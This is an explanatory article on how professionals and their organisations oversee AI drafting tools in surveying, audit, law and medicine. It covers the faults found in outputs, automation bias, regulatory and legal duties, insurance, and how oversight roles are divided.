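# Practitioner-Led Oversight of AI Tools in Professional Organisations

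## What practitioner-led oversight of AI tools is

Practitioner-led oversight of AI tools means that the professionals who use AI in their own work also check and control it. For example, a solicitor might compare an AI-drafted note with the contract it is based on, or a senior radiologist might review last month's scans for anything that both the software and the duty doctor missed. Law firms, hospitals, audit firms and surveyors use tools that draft, summarise, search and flag. Many of these tools are built on large language models, which are programs that generate text in response to written instructions. The text is often good enough to send out almost unread, but a qualified person is still responsible for it.

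Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system and step in when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is deliberate, in the paper's sense, if an organisation assigns people to the job and trains them for it. The paper's test of success is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

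They also separate the task from its oversight. In their hospital example, the task is carried out by a radiologist using software that highlights suspected bleeding on head scans. Two people provide oversight: a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. One person can fill both roles, as when a radiologist overrides a wrong result and reports the pattern to colleagues.

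### Practitioners, deployers and use cases

A practitioner is a qualified professional who uses an AI tool in work for which they or their organisation must answer. The organisation is the deployer, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page on the European Union's AI Act defines as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The supplier, which the Act calls the "provider", develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A firm that builds a tool for its own staff can be both. In *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, the professional standard of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), Jenner Pullinger and Rowlands (2025) expect most surveying firms to use third-party systems instead.

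A deployer approves a use case rather than a tool in general. A use case is one tool applied to one defined professional task, with stated inputs, users and limits. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) wrote for UK audit firms, also takes the use case as its unit. A tool that summarises board minutes well enough to help an auditor decide where to look may be no good at extracting figures from contracts. How broadly to define a use case is a matter of judgement. Broad definitions mean fewer approvals, but each one may take more work to reach the same level of assurance.

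A hypothetical property adviser has bought an AI tool that drafts 5,000 summaries of commercial leases a year. A surveyor reviews each draft before it goes to a client, who may rely on it when deciding whether to buy a building or serve notice on a tenant. Four per cent of the drafts, or 200 a year, contain a material error, meaning one that could change the advice or the outcome for the client, such as a missing break clause (a right to end the lease early) or a rent review date that is a year out. A surveyor who reviews ten drafts a week sees a faulty one about every two and a half weeks. Much of the difficulty is that the drafts in between are fine. The firm also doesn't know the error rate at the start, because it knows only about the errors its surveyors notice.

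### Why check a tool that someone else built

The supplier has tested the tool, perhaps thoroughly, but not on this adviser's leases. The FRC accepts that third-party assurance can be valuable and adds that a firm may still run its own tests in its own use case. Audit firms usually cannot inspect the data a supplier used to train a language model, so they may have to rely more on testing the output than they would for other software.

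Average accuracy can hide large differences between contracts. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) masked a clause in each of 119 recent contracts and had six language models pick the missing text. The models were right 87% of the time, and none scored below 84%. But fifteen contracts accounted for about three quarters of the errors, and all six models missed the same five, so switching between models would not have helped with those. The models did best, at 93.6%, where the missing clause matched the default. If the same pattern holds for leases, a firm with mostly standard leases can expect accuracy above 87%, while a firm that specialises in unusual ones should expect it to be lower.

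Published test scores are a weak substitute for a firm's own tests, partly because errors in the test documents and answer keys can make the scores hard to interpret. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) describes a public dataset of annotated leases as full of errors and inconsistencies. One lease, from Chongqing, has a term of "five years" but runs from 1 January 2009 to 31 December 2014, which is six years, and a certificate in the same document ends the term in 2013. For another lease, the end date in the answer key is a reference to an article of the Commercial Code.

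*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that companies that sell AI chat tools warn users that the system can make mistakes and recommend checking important information, which leaves much of the oversight to the user. In a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Maxine Setiawan, a data scientist at the consultancy Accenture, observed that people who use a bought-in tool are far removed from those who designed it and may not know how to spot its errors. They can learn to, though, and under the RICS standard the firm stays accountable for each output, whoever built the tool.

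### The tool, the judgement and the finished work

The tool, the practitioner's judgement about its output, and the finished work that reaches the client all need checking. Any one of them can fail while the other two look sound.

Suppose the adviser's tool starts dropping the conditions attached to tenants' break rights. The surveyors know to look for these conditions and restore them every time. Clients receive correct summaries and the reviews are excellent, but the tool is getting worse. The firm may not find out until the surveyor who is best at break clauses goes on leave.

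Or suppose the tool works as it always has, but one surveyor has stopped opening the leases. She reads each draft and signs it if it sounds fluent. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. On average, twenty-four in twenty-five drafts contain no material error, so for weeks her finished summaries are as good as anyone's.

The finished work can also be wrong when the draft and the review both look right. For example, a lease may allow the tenant to leave in 2028, but a later deed, which nobody uploaded, moved that date to 2031. The tool can summarise the lease accurately and the surveyor can confirm the summary line by line, but the client's final report will still give the date as 2028.

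The firm has to check for each of these failures differently. Running the tool on leases with known answers would expose the dropped conditions, but it would not show that the surveyor no longer opens the leases. To catch that, the firm has to plant a known mistake in a draft and see whether she finds it. To find the missing deed, someone has to compare the finished report with the whole property file. Written instructions to reviewers do not replace these checks. Johann Laux, who leads a research project on the law of oversight, said on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that an organisation can give a reviewer two sheets of guidance and tick the box, but has to test the reviewer afterwards to learn whether the guidance works. He acknowledged that such testing is slow and costly.

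The FRC divides the risks to audit quality in a similar but not identical way. It distinguishes deficient outputs from the misuse of good ones. In its example of misuse, a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises the passages it finds. The auditor mistakes this for a complete summary of the contracts and so does not look for other obligations that the accounts should reflect. The FRC adds the risk that a firm's methodology falls short of auditing standards, even when the output is sound and staff follow the methodology exactly. Checking individual drafts is unlikely to reveal this fault, because it lies in the methodology the firm approved.

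### Five faults in an output

The FRC names five faults in language model output. Each name describes what is wrong with the text, whatever the cause, so a reviewer can use it without deciding what the models understand.

A hallucination is information that the model has fabricated. The best-known professional example is a citation to a court case that doesn't exist. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust report in *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* that by early 2026 a public database listed more than 1,300 cases of AI hallucination, typically in court submissions. In one dispute, a US contract appeals board struck out a party's entire brief because it relied on fabricated citations. A false citation is at least easy to detect by looking up the case.

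An omission is something missing from the output that should be there, so the reviewer has nothing in the draft to look up. Sawhney and colleagues give the example of a lease summary that misses how an unusual break clause or service charge provision affects the client. *ContractEval* (2025) measured how often models answered "no related clause" when the contract contained one. The rate was about 1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but 25% to 28% for some small open models. Newer models have overtaken all of these, but the wide spread is still a good reason to ask which model a tool uses.

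A distortion keeps the information but misrepresents its meaning, emphasis or implications. For example, a radiologist writes that a scan cannot rule out a small fracture, but the AI-drafted letter to the patient's family doctor reads "no fracture".

Faulty reasoning is an illogical or unsupported argument, which can still reach a correct conclusion. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had two legal experts mark a system's responses to 300 questions about residential tenancies in New South Wales. The experts looked for wrong answers and for serious failures, such as relying on law from the wrong jurisdiction or the wrong kind of tenancy. Two versions of the system were both 83.7% accurate, but 11.7% of one version's responses contained a serious failure, compared with 8.0% for the other, which had an extra step to compare statements with the cited evidence. The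 researchers used a single small model that is now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current tools. The method is still useful, because a firm that marked only the final answers would have missed the difference between these two versions.

An inconsistency is an unjustified contradiction within an output or between an output and an earlier one. For example, an AI-drafted audit memo describes a customer contract as running for two years but spreads the revenue over three. A reviewer who finds one should check the source before attributing the contradiction to the tool, since documents can also contradict themselves, as the Chongqing lease does.

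### Approving, supervising and governing

Practitioners can approve each output (human-in-the-loop), supervise a system while it runs (human-on-the-loop), or govern its use over time (human-in-command). The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* use these terms. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* explains the approaches in similar plain language and also recommends clear oversight roles for third-party tools.

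The meaning of "human in the loop" is not settled. The FRC applies the term to anyone who directs, authorises or reviews a system's actions or outputs at runtime. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish people by their causal role. A person is a gate if the process cannot produce a result without them, and a switch if it runs by default and they can intervene. The adviser's surveyors are gates, because no summary leaves the firm without a signature. Promise Akwaowo, who works on AI governance at Royal Mail Group, describes an automated claims process that takes in information, assesses eligibility and responds within seconds. That process has no gate unless someone builds one, and a supervisor watching it would be a switch.

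A gate that requires someone to approve every output is not enough for oversight, because a person who clicks "approve" without thinking meets the formal requirement but protects nobody. Baum and Laux also show why the timing of a check matters. A manager who reviews a batch of summaries before release can still spare a client a bad one. If she reviews it afterwards, she can only protect later clients, by changing the tool, its instructions or how staff use it. Limits the firm sets in advance, such as a rule that the tool may not handle leases with handwritten amendments, also affect future work.

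*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a weakness in each approach. People who must approve every output start rubber-stamping as volume rises. People supervising live become less vigilant over time, and those who govern from aggregate results notice harm to an individual late. The paper proposes layering the approaches according to the stakes. An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps towards a goal with some autonomy. Nobody can approve every step, so firms choose control points at which the agent must stop and wait for a person.

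The adviser therefore needs more than its surveyors' signatures. Somebody has to monitor the tool's performance from week to week. A tool owner, a named person accountable for the tool's approval, changes and withdrawal, has to decide which leases it may handle. Baum and Laux would want at least one of these people to be independent of the daily work, since a surveyor who produces summaries with the tool may lose the distance needed to judge it critically.

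### The order of the work

The advisory firm begins by finding out what the law and RICS require, because those requirements dictate some of its choices. It then divides the work among surveyors, technical staff, lawyers and compliance. Next it tests the tool on its own leases, approves it for a defined use or rejects it, and decides how surveyors will review each draft. Once reviews are under way, the firm plants mistakes to see whether surveyors catch them, and samples finished summaries to estimate how many errors still get through. It watches for changes in the tool throughout its use and withdraws it if performance slips too far. When an error reaches a client, the firm has to correct the advice, look for similar errors and reconsider the approval. The evidence for these steps is uneven, and a firm with little time needs to know which have the best support.

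## What law and professional rules require

In surveying, audit, law and medicine, the professional who signs AI-assisted work and the organisation that lets them use the tool are both responsible for it, even if the supplier made a mistake. The professions differ more in the records they require. A chartered surveyor must keep extensive written records and tell the client about the AI beforehand, while an English solicitor needs almost no AI-specific paperwork but may have to explain an unchecked citation to a judge.

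### Surveying

RICS sets standards for its members and regulated firms worldwide. In these standards, "must" means a provision is mandatory, and "should" means it is recommended practice, which a firm may replace with something that works as well or better. The AI standard has been in force since 9 March 2026 and has no exemption for small firms. Almost all its provisions are mandatory, including those on keeping a register of AI systems and sampling outputs.

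The requirement applies only where an AI output has a material impact on the service. Jenner Pullinger and Rowlands describe a two-step test. The firm asks whether the output can influence how it delivers the service and, if so, what kind of influence the output has in the circumstances. Typical examples of material impact are a summary that a surveyor relies on when writing a report, text that forms a significant part of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault. The adviser's lease summaries clearly meet the test, while a tool that books meetings does not. A tool that only puts leases in order of urgency is a harder case. The firm would be wise to treat it as material because it influences where a surveyor looks, much as the building recommendation does.

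A firm that finds a material impact must record that finding and its reasons. The standard does not require a record if the firm finds the impact immaterial, but a sensible firm will write one anyway, because most of the other duties then no longer apply and the firm may later have to defend its decision.

A firm must tell its clients in writing, before it uses an AI tool, when it will use AI and for what purpose. The terms of engagement must also identify the parts of the service that involve AI, explain how clients can contest its use or seek redress, and state whether and how clients can opt out. The terms must give the extent of the firm's professional indemnity cover for AI, if available.

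The adviser might write: "We use an AI tool to draft a summary of each lease. A surveyor checks every draft against the lease before we send it to you." RICS does not require the second sentence. It will reassure clients, but it is also a promise, so if one surveyor has stopped opening the leases, the firm is breaking its contract.

Confidentiality may cause more trouble than the notice. A firm may upload private and confidential information to an AI system only with prior express written consent from "affected stakeholders", and only after taking reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't define an affected stakeholder. When an adviser acts for the buyer of an office block, the leases come from the seller and contain information about tenants who have no dealings with the adviser, so the buyer's consent in an engagement letter may not be enough.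 The firm could ask the seller to obtain consent when it requests the documents, or remove confidential terms before uploading them, though removing the rent would make a lease summary much less useful.

Clients can also ask for more detail later, and the firm must be able to tell them in writing what type of system it uses, how the system works, what its limitations are, what checks the firm made beforehand, how it manages the risks, and what it decided about the reliability of the output. Clients are most likely to ask after something has gone wrong, when it is too late to create convincing records. The firm therefore needs its register, supplier checks and reliability decisions in place from the start.

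RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary proceedings and considers courts likely to do the same. CMS's *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026), a law firm's article for insurers and their clients, predicts that the standard will supply clear benchmarks in negligence claims. Even if the firm breached the standard, a client who missed a break date must still show that careless work caused the loss, and a gap in the firm's AI register would not have caused it. But a firm with no record of checks will find it harder to persuade a judge that it took reasonable care.

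### Audit

In UK audit, the firm is responsible under ISQM (UK) 1, the standard on a firm's quality management, and the partner in charge of the engagement is responsible under ISA (UK) 220, which covers the quality of a single audit (Jones, *The risks and rewards of AI*). The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) confirms that its AI guidance does not change this.

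The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) distinguishes between documentation that a firm can keep centrally and documentation that belongs on the file of a particular audit. The central record covers what the tool does, when its use is appropriate, how the firm or supplier developed it, why the firm is confident that it works, what training staff receive and how far they can understand its results. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the documentation the FRC expects the firm to keep centrally.

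If an audit team uses an approved tool to extract payment terms from 400 customer contracts, the audit file should briefly explain the tool and its purpose, identify the version, and record any settings the team changed and the data or prompts it entered. It should also show why the tool suited this client, how the team made sure the 400 contracts were complete and accurate, and how the results informed its conclusions. The file should include evidence of central approval too, but if the firm has approved the tool for every audit, it can keep that evidence centrally. If the software blocks every version except the latest approved one, the firm can document that control once, and teams don't need to record version numbers.

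These expectations apply to tools that perform audit procedures. A chatbot that answers questions about the firm's methodology may not need to be documented on the audit file if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the audit report without that record. The FRC also accepts less documentation when a team checks every output against its cited source, because the audit then depends less on the AI. It warns that too much documentation can take time away from work that would do more for audit quality.

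Bought-in tools are harder to document, so the FRC allows firms to rely on independent assurance that a tool works as intended. If the supplier updates a tool continuously without version numbers, the firm has to document how it makes sure the tool remains suitable.

The FRC's guidance adds no binding rules. The FRC assesses firms only against the auditing and quality management standards, and it uses the guidance to explain how it interprets them.

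### Law

The main English authority is the High Court's decision in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which concerned two cases where AI had produced, or was suspected of producing, false material in court documents. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before advising a client or going to court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI research. The judges compared this with relying on a trainee's work, and solicitors are already accountable for work others do on their behalf.

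The judges also said that managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers, who may never use the tool themselves, must take practical and effective measures to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and meets these duties. At future hearings of this kind, the court may ask whether they did. Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts* reports that the judges considered guidance insufficient on its own. A managing partner who can show only a policy and the email that circulated it therefore has weak evidence of compliance. Training records and spot-check results would be stronger evidence, although the court did not prescribe any particular document.

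The court can criticise a lawyer publicly, make the lawyer pay costs, strike out a case, refer the lawyer to a regulator or begin contempt proceedings. It can refer the most serious cases to the police. A lawyer is in contempt only if they knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. Carelessness does not meet that test, but the judges thought that false citations were likely to justify a referral to the regulator and that criticism alone would rarely be enough.

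English lawyers have no general duty to tell the court that they used AI, and the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, does not want to create one. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* summarises the council's October 2026 report, which makes 15 recommendations and relies on lawyers' existing duties to govern AI use in drafting claims and written arguments. Most respondents to the council's consultation also thought those duties were sufficient, according to Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*.

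The council recommends stricter rules for evidence. *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (Legal Futures, 2026) explains that a witness of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of the statement, because the court needs the witness's own words. Experts would have to disclose enough about their use of AI for the other side to test the evidence. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules has yet to turn these recommendations into a practice direction. Judges can already instruct experts to disclose their use of AI, and *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported one such instruction in November. Surveyors often give expert evidence on rents and values. A surveyor who uses AI for a valuation dispute already has to tell the client, and may soon have to tell the court.

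In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) is advisory and interprets model rules of conduct that states have adopted in varying forms. *Verify, Guide, Train* (Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld, 2026) quotes its position that lawyers must review AI outputs before submitting them to a court, including by checking citations and correcting errors of fact and law. The opinion also requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters their information into a tool that may learn from it, and a general clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Managers must set clear policies on the use of AI and make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow them.

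Federal appeal courts reached a similar position in 2026. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes a Sixth Circuit ruling that lawyers must verify citations whatever tools they use. The Fifth Circuit observed that the problem is now often false quotations from real cases. Looking up the case name will not reveal these, so lawyers have to read the passage in the judgment itself.

Some American courts also require a declaration. In January 2026, a Florida circuit court ordered parties to include an AI certification on every pleading, motion and other court record. This may add little protection, because a lawyer who signs a brief without checking it can sign the certification just as carelessly, but it does make it harder to claim ignorance afterwards.

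### Medicine

In England, a company that makes software for diagnosis or treatment must generally comply with medical device law. A hospital that uses the software has separate duties under DCB0160, an NHS standard for organisations that deploy health software. Under the 2018 version, before the software goes live, the hospital must identify how it could harm patients, log each hazard and its controls, and write a clinical safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training, leads this work. The hospital must revisit it when the software or its use changes.

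NHS England applied the same standard in its April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. It warned that NHS organisations may still be liable for claims arising from these products. Doctors remain answerable to the General Medical Council for their decisions.

US hospitals have no general federal duty to write a comparable safety case. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software that counts as a medical device, mainly through duties on the manufacturer. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Exempt tools do not go through FDA review, so hospitals have more reason to run their own tests.

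Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries to which a regulated device may have contributed. A federal anti-discrimination rule issued in 2024 also required them, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that support patient care decisions. Much of the rest depends on malpractice law, state licensing boards and the hospital's own policies.

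### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties for deployers apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the supplier's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must monitor the system, and must suspend it and alert the supplier and the authorities if it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also keep any automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller businesses.

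Many professional tools fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Annex III, one list of high-risk uses, covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring of individuals and certain decisions about public benefits. It includes AI that helps a judge research and apply the law, but not a law firm's research tool or the adviser's lease tool. If the adviser's firm used AI to rank job applicants or score the creditworthiness of people renting flats, that system would be high-risk and the firm would have many more duties. The Act can also apply to a firm outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

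The other way a tool can be high-risk is through product safety law. Software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Many AI tools that analyse scans meet this condition, so the hospitals that use them will have deployer duties.

Neither group of duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. The Annex III duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit some requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products where sector law gives equivalent protection. It did not change the deployer duties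 in Article 26 or include them in that power, so a hospital should not assume they will be removed.

The amendment weakened the duty on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. Article 4 originally required suppliers and deployers to ensure, to their best extent, that their staff had a sufficient level of literacy. They must now take measures to help staff develop that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers wanted to avoid adding to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller businesses. *AI literacy*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the Act's definition, which covers the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks.

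A firm that reads this as permission to cut training may breach its professional rules. RICS still requires every member who uses AI in surveying services to understand the basic types of system, their limits and how they fail, and the risks of error, bias and data misuse. Regulated firms must also set expectations for relevant training at least once a year. A surveyor in Munich must meet both sets of rules, and the RICS rules are stricter.

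### The duties side by side

The table covers duties that bear on the use of AI, including older duties that never mention it.

| Regime | Individual's duty | Organisation's duty | Required record | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveying (RICS) | Judge whether an output is reliable | Govern AI use and tell clients in advance | AI register, risk register, reliability decisions, client terms | Disciplinary action, including expulsion |
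| Audit (UK) | Engagement partner answers for the audit | Run a quality management system that covers the tools | Central record of the tool and evidence on the audit file | Fines or exclusion from the profession |
| Law (England) | Check AI research against authoritative sources | Leaders take practical and effective measures | No general AI record | Costs orders, referral to a regulator, contempt |
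| Law (US) | Verify filings and protect client information | Set policies and supervise staff | AI certificates in some courts | Penalties, referral to the bar, loss of the case |
| Medicine (England) | Clinician answers for the decision | Assess and manage clinical risk | Hazard log and clinical safety case | Action by regulators, negligence claims |
| Medicine (US) | Clinician meets the standard of care | Report certain device harms and reduce discrimination | Reports and files on device incidents | Malpractice claims, licensing action, federal enforcement |
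| EU AI Act (high-risk uses) | No separate professional duty | Assign competent oversight and monitor the system | System logs for at least six months | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### What insurers need to know

Professional indemnity insurance covers a firm against claims that its work was negligent. The policy that pays is usually the one in force when the client makes the claim. If an adviser misses a break clause in 2026 and the client discovers the mistake and claims in 2029, the firm will need its 2029 policy to cover it. A firm that checks its AI cover only when it buys the tool could miss an exclusion added at a later renewal.

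Under the Insurance Act 2015, a UK business must disclose to its insurer every material circumstance it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt a careful insurer to ask more. An adviser that uses AI to draft 5,000 client documents a year should probably disclose this even if the proposal form has no question about AI. If it doesn't, and the insurer would have charged a higher premium, the insurer can reduce what it pays on a claim.

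CMS expects insurers and brokers to consider how the RICS standard affects how they assess risk, what cover they offer and how they investigate claims. Weightmans advises insurers to review how the law firms and experts they use govern AI, to make sure the work can withstand a judge's scrutiny. An insurer may therefore question a law firm both as the firm's client and as its underwriter. Neither article lists questions, but the RICS records suggest that insurers are likely to ask which tools the firm uses and for what work, who checks the output, what errors they have found, and how much liability the supplier accepts.

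Once the adviser measures its tool's errors, it has an uncomfortable figure to disclose, 200 faulty drafts a year. Avoiding the measurement offers little protection, because the Act also covers what a reasonable search of the firm's own information would have revealed, and the surveyors' corrections are in its files. A firm that can report both the errors in its drafts and the share that its reviewers catch gives an underwriter better information.

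### How much the rules should spell out

The FRC leaves the nature and extent of safeguards to professional judgement. *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, collected reactions from people who work with the guidance. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, found the guidance's three categories of risk a useful starting point. He was disappointed that automation bias received only one paragraph, on page 35, and wanted more on how to question suppliers, since most AI in audit comes as a feature of an existing product. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, pointed out that the guidance assumes teams of technology and methodology specialists that small firms don't have.

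Jones adds that firms want more worked examples and a clearer division of responsibilities between developers and users. She also reports ICAEW's concern that independent assurance of third-party products may be hard to obtain in such a young market. This concern weakens the FRC's suggestion that firms use such assurance when they cannot inspect how a supplier's tool works.

The regulator bases its case on how much tools and their uses vary. In its 2026 guidance, the FRC explains that one safeguard can make up for another. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, lighter review may be enough. If staff write their own prompts, central tests are a weaker guide to how the tool will perform when they use it, and reviewers may need to check more closely. A rule that a second person must recheck one output in ten would waste time in the first situation and might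 miss too many errors in the second. The FRC also accepts a higher risk of faulty output if the AI procedure reduces the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion more than the alternatives would. For example, a tool that reads every contract and makes some mistakes could be better than an auditor who reads 25 of them perfectly.

That is a good argument against fixed quotas for review. But suppliers and automation bias raise much the same problems across firms, so it doesn't justify saying so little about them. RICS has shown that a regulator can write one minimum list of supplier questions and require every firm to use it.

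Even so, the detailed RICS rules mostly cover what to record. They require samples "at regular intervals" but give no sample size, and they require surveyors to decide whether an output is reliable but give no acceptable error rate. The adviser could complete every form and still not know whether 200 faulty drafts a year is too many. It has to set its own limit, based on what a missed break clause could cost a client and how many errors its surveyors catch, and promptly record its reasons. Specialists can help with this in a large firm, but in a firm of three surveyors the same people have to choose the tool, test it, check its drafts and keep the records.

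## Dividing the work among practitioners, technical staff, lawyers and compliance

The property adviser needs about ten surveyors, each reviewing ten drafts a week, to cover 5,000 summaries a year. Suppose it also employs an IT manager, a lawyer and a compliance officer. Each of them can find out something about the tool that the others can't, so the firm has to decide who answers which question and who makes the final decision.

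### What each function can answer

Suppose the tool has started dropping break conditions, as in the earlier example. A surveyor can see that a tenant who relies on the summary may serve notice, leave some rent unpaid and remain bound to the lease for another five years. She can therefore judge whether the draft is good enough for the client, but she probably can't tell why the conditions disappeared.

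The IT manager can look for the cause. The supplier may have changed the model, a colleague may have edited the instructions, or the upload may be cutting off the last pages of long leases. If he finds none of these, he can report that the system is running as built, but its summaries may still be poor.

The lawyer reads the supply contract to see whether the supplier had to give notice of a change, and the client's terms to see what the firm promised. The compliance officer checks whether someone approved the tool for these leases and whether a surveyor signed each review, as the firm's own process requires. In organisations large enough to have internal auditors, they test whether all of this works. An auditor might trace 20 summaries back to their leases and find 20 signatures but little evidence that anyone had opened the leases.

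Some evidence about an AI tool can be interpreted only by two functions working together. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a chapter of a guide for academic medical centres, matches each measure of a tool to the people who can interpret it. Data scientists review accuracy across patient groups, for example, while department heads review how often staff reject the tool's output. A high rejection rate may mean the tool is inaccurate, or that it is accurate but presents its results badly. A data scientist can test the accuracy, but needs the clinicians to explain what they dislike about the presentation.

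### The three lines model

Organisations with an internal audit function often divide these roles using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) introduced in 2013 as the "three lines of defense". The current version, published on 8 July 2026, is in the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Managers and operational staff, the first line, own the risks and run the controls. Specialists in the second line support, monitor and challenge the first line. Internal audit, the third line, gives the board independent assurance.

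At the adviser, the surveyors are the first line and the compliance officer is the second. The IT manager is harder to place because he both maintains and tests the tool. The risk specialist Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, raises the same difficulty about information security and finance. He prefers the new definition of the second line to the old one but finds it so broad that many more functions now fit it, and he doubts that the model would change any board decision.

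He has a point about the labels, but the model's rule that internal auditors must not make management decisions is more useful. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, explains that they may give advice as long as they leave the decision to management. An internal auditor can therefore suggest how to test a lease tool, but if she approves it, she cannot later give independent assurance about the approval. The adviser has no internal auditors, so it could pay a surveyor from another firm to examine its arrangements once a year.

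### Tool owners and methodology teams in audit firms

The Financial Reporting Council's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) certify the tools their auditors use to assess risk and gather evidence. The FRC sent the firms a request for information in April 2024, met each of them that summer and compared their answers in the autumn. It also read their policies and followed a small sample of tools through certification. The findings were about a year old when the FRC published them on 24 June 2025. At the time of the review, the firms used generative AI only for aids such as chatbots, which the review did not cover.

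Firms typically certified a tool for use across many audits only after the tool owner, the business and the methodology team had approved it. The methodology team consists of the specialists who maintain the firm's audit procedures. Technical staff can show that a tool adds up a client's journal entries correctly, but the methodology team has to decide whether the result counts as audit evidence and what else the auditor must do. Most of the firms explicitly recorded this team's sign-off.

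Ownership was less clear for tools that came from a firm's global network. Some UK firms fully certified these tools themselves, relying partly on the global tests. Others did no further testing, although their staff had usually contributed to the global work. Only two of the six firms required a UK owner for these tools. The FRC does not require one, but it considers UK certification an effective way to cover matters such as data confidentiality and local audit methodology. A surveying firm has the same problem if its American parent buys a lease tool for every office, because the people who tested it on New York leases may know little about English break clauses.

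Owners also had to notice when a tool had changed enough to need certifying again, and most firms relied on them to do this informally. Two firms asked their UK owners to confirm each year whether there had been significant changes or problems and whether the documents were up to date. Asking once a year takes little effort, and the firm should also find out if an owner has left or moved to another job.

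The people who use the tools bear most of the responsibility for individual outputs. In Accounting Today's *AI in accounting*, Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG says every professional at the firm answers for what their AI assistant produces. A central council tests the firm's models, publishes report cards on them and checks a dashboard daily for improper use. At RSM, another US accounting firm, AI-drafted papers on tax positions go to the user, then to supervisors and tax specialists.

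### Clinical safety officers and AI leads in hospitals

NHS standards put a clinician in charge of safety at both the supplier and the hospital. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that the supplier must appoint its own clinical safety officer while developing a product. Medilink's *So… Why Do I Need a Clinical Safety Officer?* adds that this role should not exist in name only.

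Many hospitals give their safety officers too little time to do the job. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* used freedom-of-information requests in early 2025 to survey NHS trusts and integrated care boards, the regional bodies that plan services. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, published in August 2026, summarises the results and a follow-up analysis. The 211 organisations that responded reported 14,848 digital technologies, of which 70% had no documented safety assurance and 17% had complete documentation. Trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time equivalent safety officers and boards had 0.4, or roughly one officer for every 70 technologies overall.

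Officers probably had even less time than that, because most did the work alongside other duties. Eleven organisations had made it part of a senior leader's job, such as the chief nurse's. The researchers point out that these leaders have influence but the least time. Their figures cover all digital technology, so they don't show how well hospitals oversee AI, but the same officer is likely to be responsible for AI tools too.

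Responsibility can also get lost between teams. *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026), by HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, examined prescribing software rather than AI. It found that digital safety and patient safety teams may work in isolation from each other, and that hospitals usually bought the software through a temporary project team and disbanded the team once the software was in place. If a nurse reports a wrong dose to the patient safety team, the person who keeps the software's hazard log may therefore never hear about it.

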